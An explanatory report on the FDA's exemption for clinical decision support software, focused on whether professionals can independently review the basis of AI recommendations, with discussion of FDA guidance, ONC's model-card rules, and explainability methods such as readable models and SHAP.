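# Can Professionals Independently Review an AI Recommendation? The Test That Exempts Decision Support Software from Regulation

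## The exemption for decision support software and how the FDA reads it

Clinical decision support software gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It ranges from simple alerts about harmful drug interactions to programs that rank chemotherapy drugs for a particular patient. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions. The fourth is that the developer must intend the software to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. It is much harder to picture how a professional could do this for an AI model that turns a patient's record into a recommendation using millions of numerical weights than for a program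 that looks up a published guideline.

### What it means for software to be a device

Software can be a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *The 21st Century Cures Act (Division A of P.L. 114-255)* explains that the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA authority over software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating, curing, easing or preventing disease. A program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor fits that description, so it is a device unless an exemption applies.

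According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, a product that counts as a device is subject to premarket review (the regulator's examination of a product before sale), labeling rules, registration of the company and its products, and rules on quality systems. These requirements are stricter for riskier devices. The FDA sorts devices into three classes, and about two-thirds of listed devices, nearly all of them in the lowest class, are exempt from premarket review. Most of the others reach the market by one of two main routes. In premarket approval, the FDA judges whether the device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use. In "510(k)" clearance, it judges whether the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The Congressional Research Service points out that the FDA may never have assessed the safety and effectiveness of that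 existing device.

The benefit of the exemption therefore depends on the program. The developer of a low-risk program avoids some registration and paperwork, while the developer of a program that would otherwise need clearance or approval avoids FDA review altogether. Developers make the first judgment about whether the exemption applies, because software that is not a device requires no submission to the agency.

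### Why Congress acted

The idea that human review can replace regulation predates the 2016 law. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, the FDA issued a draft policy in 1987 that exempted computer products from registration and premarket notification if they allowed "competent human intervention", and it repeated the policy in 1989. The rationale was that a clinician would check and interpret the output before it could affect anyone's health.

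Mobile apps made the question pressing again. In 2013, and again in a February 2015 update, the FDA announced that it would focus on apps that could endanger patients if they malfunctioned. The update did not address decision support software, some of which was already using algorithms to produce recommendations for individual patients. Representative Marsha Blackburn had introduced the SOFTWARE Act in October 2013. Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act Seen as Status Quo for CDS Software* describes the bill as an attempt to give developers certainty by removing the lowest-risk software from FDA oversight. A later version of the bill became section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016.

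The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026) describes the purpose of section 3060(a) as deterring over-regulation of low-risk tools while keeping the FDA's authority over software that replaces a professional's decision-making. A lawyer named Thompson gave the rationale more exactly while the bill was on its way to the Senate. In Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*, he called it common sense that software merely supports a physician who can "double check the basis for any recommendation". His argument assumes, as he stated, that the physician has access to all of the underlying information. Much of the dispute is about whether that assumption holds for a modern AI model.

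### The four conditions

Section 3060(a) added a new section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under its paragraph (1)(E), a software function is not a device if the developer intends it:

1. not to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
2. to display, analyze or print medical information, whether about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines;
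3. to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition;
4. to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

The software must meet all four conditions. The first alone keeps much of medical AI under regulation, because it rules out any program that analyzes scans, pathology slides or heart tracings. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA guidance now in force, draws the line by type of data. Exempt software may use a single blood glucose result from a laboratory, which counts as medical information, but not a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which counts as a pattern. Software can qualify if it works from a radiologist's written report, but not if it analyzes the image itself.

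The first three conditions do not concern how a program gets from its inputs to its output, so a large neural network that takes in diagnoses, laboratory values and age can satisfy them as easily as a lookup table can. Only the fourth condition can separate software that a professional can check from software that a professional must take on trust.

Congress put that condition, the independent-review criterion, into one long clause. In the U.S. Code, the software must have the purpose of enabling the professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that "it is not the intent" that the professional "rely primarily on any of such recommendations" in a diagnosis or treatment decision about an individual patient. Section 520(o) contains no definition of the words that matter most, and five of them are open to more than one reading:

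- *Intended.* The test attaches to the purpose of the product, which regulators judge mainly from what the manufacturer says about it. Professionals may in practice use it quite differently.
- *Independently.* This could mean with the professional's own knowledge, with evidence from outside the software, or only without being rushed.
- *Review.* Reading an explanation is a kind of review. So is checking a recommendation closely enough to catch it when it is wrong, which is a far more demanding activity.
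- *Basis.* The word could refer to a guideline, to the patient data that went in, to studies of the software's accuracy, or to the computation that produced this particular output.
- *Rely primarily.* Congress allowed some reliance, evidently, and set no threshold for how much.

The FDA can bring an exempt software function back under regulation if it finds that its use "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". It must publish the finding and the evidence with a proposed order, and take comments for at least 30 days. It must also consider, among other factors, whether a professional has "a reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the recommendation. This factor concerns the circumstances in which professionals work, while the exemption's fourth condition concerns the software's purpose. The agency also keeps its authority over any software that meets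 the legal criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device.

### From the 2017 draft to the guidance of January 2026

The FDA gave the first official reading of the new section in *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), a draft issued for comment on 8 December of that year. Holland & Knight (2017), a law firm that considered the fourth condition vague, welcomed the added detail. The FDA wanted software to explain its purpose, its intended user, its inputs and the rationale for each recommendation. It also set the demanding standard that the user should be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software. Covington's *FDA Outlines Updated Approach to Regulating Digital Health Technologies* (2017) adds that the sources behind the rationale should be publicly available.

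A model trained on private patient records would have difficulty meeting either requirement, because its sources are not public and a doctor cannot redo its calculation. The 2018 paper *Genetic database software as medical devices* reported the concern that inscrutable algorithms were already "eroding" the exception for software that a competent human can check, since reviewers could not meaningfully second-guess the results.

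The FDA issued a second draft, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019), in September 2019 and a final version on 28 September 2022. The final version was stricter, requiring software to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption. The FDA now justified part of its reading by the risk that professionals would defer to the software. Senator Bill Cassidy, then the senior Republican on the Senate health committee, objected in the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024). He wrote that the agency had ignored a directive from Congress and expanded its authority without showing that the tools were likely to cause serious harm. He asked what evidence it had reviewed on deference to software and why it had not used formal rulemaking. RAPS's *Senate HELP proposes reforms* describes a later committee report on FDA reform that also faulted the 2022 guidance.

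Part of Cassidy's complaint does not quite fit the statute. The FDA needs a finding of likely serious harm to bring software that already meets the four conditions back under regulation. In 2022 the agency was interpreting those conditions, and the statute does not require such a finding for that. But his question about evidence was fair.

Cassidy chaired the committee by 6 January 2026, when the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance. Law firms differed over how much had changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental, while Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) described major changes in how the FDA reads the third condition. On 29 January the agency replaced the new guidance with a slightly corrected version, which deletes leftover references to time-critical decision-making on two pages. The FDA still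 holds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition.

The FDA's current guidance no longer contains the 2017 standard that a professional should be able to reach the same recommendation alone. Instead, the FDA recommends plain-language disclosures detailed enough for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation. The sources need not be public either. It can be enough that the developer has communicated the information to the user. Understanding the basis of a recommendation is easier than reproducing it, so an AI product is much more likely to meet the current standard.

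The guidance is the FDA's interpretation of the statute. It does not bind the FDA or anyone else, and a developer may take another approach if it satisfies the statute. The FDA can also revise its interpretation fairly quickly, as the two versions of January 2026 show. More change may be coming. American and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

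### Software that gives a single recommendation

The largest change of 2026 concerns software that gives a single answer. The FDA reads the third condition as covering software that offers a professional information and options. A list of treatments, ranked or unranked, meets the condition. Software that delivers "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not, because the agency believes it no longer just supports a decision. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics complained that developers had to pad their output with options even when the guidelines favored one course.

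The FDA has kept the reading but added an exception. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions, the agency intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not plan to enforce the applicable rules. The software is still legally a device, and its developer depends on a policy that the FDA could withdraw. For that reason, the American Hospital Association asked in August 2026 for the policy to be made permanent.

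One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the result of a blood test for a heart hormone. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against it. The policy no longer covers the program, and FDA oversight continues, if it predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours or adds genomic data with no established relevance to the recommendation. The first change reduces the time available to the professional and the second brings in less established data, but neither necessarily makes the software more complex.

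Arnold & Porter note that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so the developer decides, at least at first, whether only one option qualifies. A professional who sees a single answer instead of a ranked list has to think of alternatives unaided. Single-answer software must still satisfy the independent-review criterion, so that criterion matters more under the new policy than it did under the 2022 guidance.

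### Who counts as a professional

The exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. The FDA defines these broadly, as people whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. Nurses, pharmacists, dentists, social workers and technologists all count, so the person reviewing the software's recommendation may have much less training in the relevant field than a specialist physician. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers remains a device, although under separate policies the FDA does not enforce the rules for some of it. The exemption leaves this software out because Congress let the professional's judgment replace the regulator's, and patients cannot provide that judgment.

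### Automation bias

People tend to follow automated suggestions too readily, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The FDA distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, the professional follows wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes a wrong dose that a program proposed. In an error of omission, the professional fails to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous drug interaction because no alert appeared. The agency adds that the bias grows under time pressure, and it reads the fourth condition with this in mind. Its guidance cites one source on the point, a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support, published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. That is weak support for a claim about clinicians, and Cassidy had reason to press for more. There is now a good deal of direct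 evidence from medicine.

In the fourth condition, the words "so that" reflect Congress's assumption that professionals who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely on it too heavily. Automation bias matters to the exemption because that assumption fails if professionals defer to software even when they can check it, whatever the developer intended.

### Opaque models

An opaque model is one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, commonly because it is too complex or because its developer keeps it secret. A neural network, for example, may combine hundreds of variables through layers of arithmetic that correspond to no clinical concept. Even a simple scoring formula is opaque if the developer keeps it secret and the doctor sees only the score. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy but does little for complexity, because a doctor who received every weight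 in a large network would understand it hardly any better.

On the FDA's reading, an AI product can qualify for the exemption if its developer discloses enough about it. The agency lists AI and machine learning, along with expert panels and statistical modeling, among the approaches a developer might describe to users. It wants adequate background information in plain language, however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary.

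Others think that this exempts software that the wording of the statute would not. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a 2026 paper on generative AI and misdiagnosis, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fail the criterion if it is taken seriously, because the real basis of their output is probability calculations over fragments of text, which nobody can lay out for a clinician as a chain of reasoning. A model's explanation of its answer is more output of the same kind, and a source it cites may be invented, or may be real but not support the claim. The FDA and these critics disagree more about what "basis" means than about how the models work.

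## What counts as the basis of a recommendation

The "basis" of a recommendation could mean five different things: the patient data that the software used, the outside sources it relied on, the logic it applied to this patient, the evidence that its method works in general, or the computation that produced the output. Congress did not say which it meant. This matters little for a simple program, because the developer can supply all five in a few pages. The developer of an opaque model can supply some of them easily and others hardly at all, so whether the software can qualify for the exemption depends largely on what "basis" means.

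### One recommendation, five meanings

Suppose two decision support programs produce the same list of treatments for a 72-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Both put a blood thinner at the top. One program applies a published guideline that scores the risk of stroke in points. The other is a neural network that its developer trained on the records of 400,000 earlier patients.

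The patient data are the items the program took from his record, such as his age, blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. His doctor can compare them with the chart and with what he tells her. She may find that the record leaves out a bleeding ulcer that another hospital treated last year, which would make a blood thinner much riskier. She can catch that error as easily with the network as with the guideline program. But if the network takes in several hundred items, she cannot tell from a list which ones mattered.

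The guideline program's outside source is the guideline. The doctor can check that the program uses the current edition and read the trials behind the guideline. The network's source is the 400,000 records, but in practice she will see only a description of them, mainly because she doesn't have time to audit them with a patient in the room. Evans and Ossorio (2018) argue in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* that federal privacy rules already let doctors inspect the patient records behind such software when they use it to treat someone.

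The logic is the series of steps from this patient's data to this recommendation. The guideline's score gives a man one point for being aged 65 to 74, one for high blood pressure and one for diabetes. This man scores three, and the guideline recommends a blood thinner for men who score two or more. His doctor can redo the sum and dispute a point, perhaps because his blood pressure was high only once, when he was in pain. With the network, she has no such steps to check. Its developer can display the variables that mattered most for him, but a separate method has to estimate them, and the estimate may not match what the network did.

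Studies of the program's results in many patients can show that the method works in general. Suppose the network's first choice matched that of a panel of heart specialists in 92 of 100 test cases. The doctor can ask who the test patients were and whether they resembled hers. Evidence of this kind can be as strong for an opaque model as for a guideline, or stronger. She cannot tell from it whether her patient is like the 92 for whom the network agreed with the panel or the eight for whom it did not, though some people hold that such evidence is all a doctor needs.

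The remaining candidate for the basis is the computation. For the guideline program, this is the same short sum as the logic. For the network, it is millions of multiplications and additions, and the doctor could not use a printout of them, even though it would be complete. Evans and Ossorio allow that technical experts might come to trust an algorithm after inspecting its code and training data, but add that reading code explains nothing to most people.

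With the network, the doctor can still catch errors in the inputs, but she has almost no way to catch an error in how the network weighed them. She can form her own opinion about the blood thinner and notice that it differs from the software's, but that checks the recommendation rather than its basis, and she could do it without knowing the basis at all.

### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

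The FDA recommends four disclosures to developers who want to meet the fourth condition:

1. the purpose of the product, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for;
2. the medical information that it needs as input, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be;
3. a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the general approach, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
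4. relevant information about the individual patient, including any input that was missing, corrupted or unexpected.

Developers can put the first three in the software or in its labeling (the documents that accompany it). The patient-specific information should appear in the output.

This list covers patient data most fully, including both the data the software takes in generally and the data it had for the patient in question. The account of development and testing covers sources and evidence. The FDA wants enough detail about the data for a professional to judge whether they represent her own patients, and it mentions disease conditions, collection sites, sex and ethnicity. It also wants her to be able to see where the software's performance was untested or varied widely. She can learn from the statement of purpose whether the developer had patients like hers in mind, but the statement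 is not a basis in any of the five senses.

The list requires less about the software's logic. A developer can summarize the general approach at a level of detail that suits the user. The agency adds that a clear view of how the logic was applied to the patient "will aid" a professional's understanding, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline or comparing them with a reference database. But it does not make this a separate item on the list, and it does not ask for the computation.

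The FDA also wants developers to avoid overloading users and to prioritize the information that matters most for the decision. This is sensible, since clinicians are unlikely to read a long explanation, but it leaves the developer to judge what a reviewer needs to see. The agency says that some developers may need to run usability tests to find out whether their approach meets the fourth condition, but it does not say which developers.

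### The kidney-failure, depression and mammogram tools

The FDA illustrates its reading with hypothetical products. One lists treatment options for patients with end-stage kidney failure and qualifies for the exemption. Another ranks drugs for depression, and a third suggests follow-up after a woman's annual mammogram. These last two fail the fourth condition and remain devices. All three products support decisions that are not urgent and identify their users and patients, so those factors don't explain why only the first qualifies.

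| Meaning of "basis" | Kidney-failure tool (exempt) | Depression tool (device) | Mammogram tool (device) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data | Identified, with a note of anything missing | Identified | Not adequately disclosed |
| Sources | Named practice guidelines | Clinical studies, without the full reports | 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites |
| Logic | How the patient's data match the guidelines' criteria | No indication of which studies best match the patient | No information on the key variables |
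| Evidence | Description of validation, and the studies behind the guidelines | Not discussed | Summary of performance, without details of the datasets |
| Computation | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested |

The kidney-failure tool is the easy case because it implements practice guidelines, which the FDA expects its users to have the time and training to understand. Users can see how the guidelines were developed and which of the patient's characteristics match the criteria for each treatment. They do not see the computation, but seeing it would add nothing to their understanding of the logic, because the program matches data to published criteria.

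The depression tool's method is not obviously opaque either. It ranks drugs by outcomes reported in clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The FDA faults it because users cannot get the full study reports, and because the software does not show which studies most closely match the patient or give other considerations, such as drug label warnings. The agency also describes a cancer tool that works similarly, ranking chemotherapy drugs by outcomes in a database of studies. That tool qualifies for the exemption because it identifies the full reports, summarizes the strength of each study, points to the closest matches and supplies the warnings. The developer of the depression tool could apparently make it exempt without changing how it ranks the drugs.

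The mammogram tool is closer to modern AI because its developer trained an algorithm on a large set of cases. The software uses the patient's record, including the mammogram report, to list follow-up options. The FDA gives three reasons why a professional cannot review the basis of that list. First, she cannot tell what information the software considers. Second, she cannot judge whether the results would hold for her patients, because she does not know whether the developer kept the validation cases separate from the development cases, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. (A model tested on cases it has already learned from will look better than it is.) Third, she has no information about the key variables that influenced the recommendations.

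### Would fuller disclosure cure the mammogram tool?

The developer could answer all three objections and leave the model as opaque as before. Listing the inputs is easy. So is describing the datasets if the developer kept proper records, although a developer that had tested the model badly would need to run a new study. Identifying the key variables is harder, because the developer may not know which of them affected the model's output in a particular woman's case. It would have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterward.

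The FDA would probably accept the repaired product. None of its three reasons is an objection to opacity itself, and elsewhere it asks for adequate background information however complex the software is. This is uncertain because the agency presents its reasons "taken together" and does not say which would have been enough alone. It also does not say whether the "key variables" are the ones that matter across all patients or the ones that mattered for this patient. A general list is much easier to produce but much less useful to a reviewer. Breast density, for example, might be the most important variable overall but have had almost no effect on this patient's result.

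Suppose a doctor uses the repaired tool for a woman with dense breasts and a clear mammogram, and it ranks routine screening in a year above an extra ultrasound. The doctor can confirm that the software had the right breast density, that the validation cases included many women like her, and that density is among the key variables. The ranking could still be wrong because the model gave far too much weight to her age. Fuller disclosure would probably fix the legal defect, but it would not give the doctor a reliable way to find that error.

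The FDA's examples of software that passes do not raise this difficulty. Besides the kidney-failure and cancer tools, the agency describes a program for patients with chronic lung disease that uses only the patient's age and average daily step count. It shows these figures next to those of similar people in a database and points out limitations such as days with no step count. A professional can follow that fairly easily. Of the five examples that depend on what the developer discloses, only the mammogram tool, which fails, is described as using an algorithm trained on past cases. The FDA has indicated that AI products can meet the fourth condition, but it has not yet described one that does.

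### Public sources and the developer's word

The FDA's position on sources has changed a good deal since its 2017 draft. In that draft, the agency wrote that practitioners could not independently evaluate a recommendation based on "non-public information". Evans and Ossorio took this to mean that opaque algorithms drawing on secret, proprietary datasets would not qualify for the exemption. They thought it strongly encouraged developers to be transparent, at least with the doctors who use their products.

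The 2026 guidance accepts information that reaches the user only from the developer. This change matters most for sources and evidence. A doctor who never reads a published trial still benefits because reviewers examined it before publication and other researchers have had the chance to find its mistakes or repeat it. If the source is a private summary from the developer, the doctor and her colleagues may be the only outside readers, and they see only what the developer chose to include. A summary could truthfully report agreement with specialists in 92% of cases and leave out the one hospital where the figure was 70%.

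Still, there is a reasonable case for the change. A strict rule that sources must be public would exclude most models trained on patient records, including well-tested ones. Making a dataset of 400,000 records public also would not make it easier for a doctor to take in.

The FDA still limits sources, but under the second condition, which concerns the medical information that software uses. It accepts peer-reviewed studies, practice guidelines and information that is "similarly independently verified and validated". One of its examples is a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a summary with a diagnostic recommendation. The program remains a device if it uses information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. The agency does not say whether the records used to train a model must meet this standard. If they must, someone other than the developer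 would presumably have to check them, which would restore part of the 2017 position.

### Software that applies knowledge and software that infers it

Evans and Ossorio classify decision support software by the source of its medical knowledge. Some programs apply well-established knowledge, such as practice guidelines, drug labels and published studies. They might, for example, warn that a new medicine conflicts with one the patient already takes. Evans and Ossorio argue that such software can do a lot of good because physicians widely disregard the warnings on drug labels and are slow to follow new guidelines.

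Other programs infer new medical knowledge from data. Evans and Ossorio give the example of software that mines the records of a hospital's intensive care patients to find which characteristics predict a good outcome, then predicts whether admission would help a particular patient or be futile. They suggest that a well-validated algorithm that learned from real outcomes might make better decisions than one based on established knowledge. The patients in clinical trials may differ from those in ordinary practice, journals favor studies in which the treatment worked, and commercial interests sometimes drive guidelines.

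When software applies a guideline, a professional can check the recommendation against a source outside the software, and her training prepares her to judge whether the guideline fits the patient. But if the software infers its own rule, there may be no outside source that contains it.

Evans and Ossorio illustrate the problem with a hypothetical algorithm. It detects that cancer patients who drive green cars tend to survive better than those who drive red ones, and uses this pattern to make accurate predictions about new patients. No plausible biological mechanism explains the result in a way a physician would find useful.

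This algorithm could be fully transparent. Its developer could disclose that it uses the color of the patient's car, along with the records that revealed the pattern, the accuracy of the predictions and the entire computation, which might be one line long. A doctor would understand all of this but still could not judge whether the rule was sound, because nothing she knows about cancer relates to the color of a car. She could only look at the evidence that the predictions had come true. A professional can review a rule only if she can see it and has some knowledge of her own to test it against.

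The FDA's second condition would probably exclude the car as an input, because information about a patient counts as medical information only if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to care. But the condition applies to each input separately, and a model can combine accepted inputs in ways that no source supports. Suppose a network learns that patients over 80 with slightly low sodium do better on the second-choice drug. Age and sodium are both ordinary medical information, but the doctor may have no more idea why this rule works than why the one about green cars does.

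Real models are usually harder to review than this because they do not apply rules one at a time. Evans and Ossorio point out that a prediction in health care may rest on many interacting factors, each with a small influence. There may then be no short list of factors that explains the decision, even statistically, and people can keep only a few factors in mind at once. They wanted the FDA to say what intelligibility requires, including whether an explanation must use fewer than 50 variables, or 10, or five, and whether each association needs a plausible cause or only a clear statistical description. The 2017 draft did not discuss machine learning and confirmed only that the simplest programs qualify, which Evans and Ossorio compared to electronic libraries. The current guidance mentions machine learning, but the FDA has set no limit on the number of variables and does not require a causal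 explanation.

For the most ambitious software, evidence may be missing as well. Evans and Ossorio describe programs that would use thousands of clinical, genetic and environmental data points about each person. Many patients would have a combination that no doctor has seen, so nobody could establish the right answer in advance and test the software against it. They suggest that the best way to validate such a program may be to put it into use and follow what happens to the patients. The first doctors to use it would therefore have no results to consult, and they would also be unable to follow its logic.

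They also worried about too strict a reading. If the FDA treated everything beyond the simplest software as unexplainable, better products could face long delays, and their developers would have little reason to spend money on making them easier to explain. This is a good argument against taking "basis" to mean only the computation, because a developer who worked hard to make a complex model understandable would then be no better off than one who did not try.

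### The 31 source attributes and their removal

Another federal rule has required disclosure about predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services like the FDA, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but in January 2024 more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

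That month ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which set new requirements for predictive tools in certified software. The rule defined these tools as technology that supports decisions with algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training or example data", according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). This definition is close to Evans and Ossorio's category of software that infers new knowledge.

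From January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these attributes identified the tool's developer and funder, its intended purpose and patients, and its known risks and limitations. They also described the training data, the validation and its results, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. People often called this set of attributes a model card. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* explains that the attributes were also meant to help organizations evaluate whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

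Of the five meanings of "basis", the attributes dealt mainly with sources and evidence. They described the tool as a whole, so a doctor could not learn from them what data it had about her patient or why it had flagged him. They also covered who paid for a product and how its developer will monitor it after release, which the FDA's four recommendations do not.

ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. Its HTI-5 final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes the source attributes and a related duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule also eliminates 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revises seven. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*,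 a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC gives its general purpose as reducing burdens on developers and supporting innovation. When ONC proposed the change in December 2025, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Nonalgorithmic reports three more specific reasons from the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. The department expects savings of $1.55 billion from HTI-5 as a whole.

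The claim about clinicians is plausible, but Nonalgorithmic reports no figures on how often they opened the cards. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed the removal, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy software, govern its use and monitor its safety. Low use at the bedside does not answer that objection, because a purchasing committee may read a model card once, before the software affects thousands of patients, and that reading could matter more than anything a doctor does with the card during a consultation.

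ONC's point about the FDA also has a gap, because software that meets the four conditions is outside the FDA's device review. Nonalgorithmic goes slightly too far in concluding that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum standard for many tools inside health records, because a developer who wants the exemption still has a reason to follow the FDA's recommendations. These overlap with the attributes on training data and validation, but they are not binding, and the developer is the first judge of whether it has followed them.

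The FDA expects professionals to review a recommendation partly by reading about the software's data and validation, often in labeling. ONC has dropped a requirement to supply much the same information, partly because clinicians seldom looked at it, even though it was available through the record software they used every day. If ONC is right about how clinicians behave, they may not do the reading the FDA expects. The patient-specific information that the FDA wants in the output is more likely to be read, since the doctor sees it together with the recommendation.

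## Whether an opaque model's explanation shows its real basis

Doctors usually want reasons with a recommendation, and developers can provide them in three ways. They can build a model simple enough for people to read, run a separate method that estimates which inputs mattered, or use a language model that writes out its own reasons. An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what produced the output. A readable model is faithful because it is its own explanation, but the other two kinds of explanation can be clear, sensible and medically correct without being faithful.

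### Readable models and the pneumonia case

A readable model might be a short scoring formula, a chart of yes-or-no questions, or a sum in which each factor adds or subtracts a visible amount. A reviewer can see every rule it applies, including any bad ones.

*Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known medical example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

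Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because the model called them low-risk would have withheld the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients, because the networks had probably learned the same rule and might have learned others that nobody could see.

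Caruana and colleagues went back to the pneumonia records with a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor and for some pairs of factors. It predicted deaths about as accurately as methods that are much harder to read. It had learned the asthma rule, along with similar ones for heart disease and chronic lung disease. Because each rule was a separate part of the sum, an expert could remove or redraw it without changing the rest.

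Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the danger, because the prediction about asthma was accurate. Someone had to see the rule and know enough medicine to find it absurd. A reviewer can do this with a readable model, though readability would not help her judge a rule like Evans and Ossorio's about green cars.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for readable models rather than explanations of opaque ones. Her argument is strong where a model uses a few dozen recorded facts about a patient. Her advice is harder to apply to software that reads free-text notes and answers in prose. Researchers have built language models with far fewer internal connections, which makes their workings easier to trace. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models would have to be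 much larger than ordinary ones to perform as well, which is impractical at present.

### A Shapley value worked by hand

Developers who keep an opaque model can add a post-hoc explanation. Two especially common methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to a patient's data, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

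Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of returning to hospital within a month. It gives 10% for a patient with neither of two factors, 20% with factor A alone, 10% with factor B alone and 40% with both. For a patient with both factors, the predicted risk is 30 percentage points higher than with neither, and the explanation method has to divide those points between A and B.

It does this by adding the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one contributes.

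| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 20 (from 20% to 40%) |
| B first, then A | 30 (from 10% to 40%) | 0 (stays at 10%) |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

The method attributes 20 of the 30 points to A and the other 10 to B. Her doctor learns that both factors raised the prediction and that A accounts for twice as much of the rise as B.

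She doesn't learn whether either factor deserves its weight, because the calculation uses only the model's outputs and doesn't compare them with what happened to real patients. If A is a previous heart attack, 20 points may be reasonable, but the four predictions and the arithmetic would be the same if A were the color of the patient's car.

The credits can also mislead her about how the model works. Suppose B is a drug that she could stop. Its credit of 10 points suggests that stopping it would reduce the predicted risk from 40% to 30%, but the model would predict 20%, its figure for A alone. A different model might predict 30% with A alone and 20% with B alone, and still predict 10% with neither and 40% with both. It would produce the same credits, but stopping B would reduce its prediction to 30%, as the credit suggests. The averaging hides the fact that B affects the first model's prediction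 only when A is present.

With 30 factors there are more than a billion combinations, so the software has to estimate the credits from a sample. To represent a patient "without" a factor such as age, it usually substitutes values from other patients. This can create combinations that no real person has, and different substitutions give different credits. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) add in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that SHAP and LIME highlight influential inputs without revealing the associations that the model has learned, so users may think the model reasoned like a human when it only used a shortcut.

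Still, credits like these can expose some errors. A doctor who saw that asthma had lowered a pneumonia patient's predicted risk by several points would have good reason to be suspicious. But she would have only one patient's figures, so she could not tell how widely the model applied the rule.

### Do post-hoc explanations only imitate the model?

Babic and colleagues (2021) object in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* that an explanation of an opaque model typically comes from a second, simpler model fitted to the first one's outputs. The second model may give the same answers for different reasons. Users then think they understand the opaque model when they understand only the simpler one.

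*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes a related point about heat maps, which color the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. A heat map shows which area was important but not what about it mattered. Viewers tend to assume that the model responded to whatever they would have noticed there themselves.

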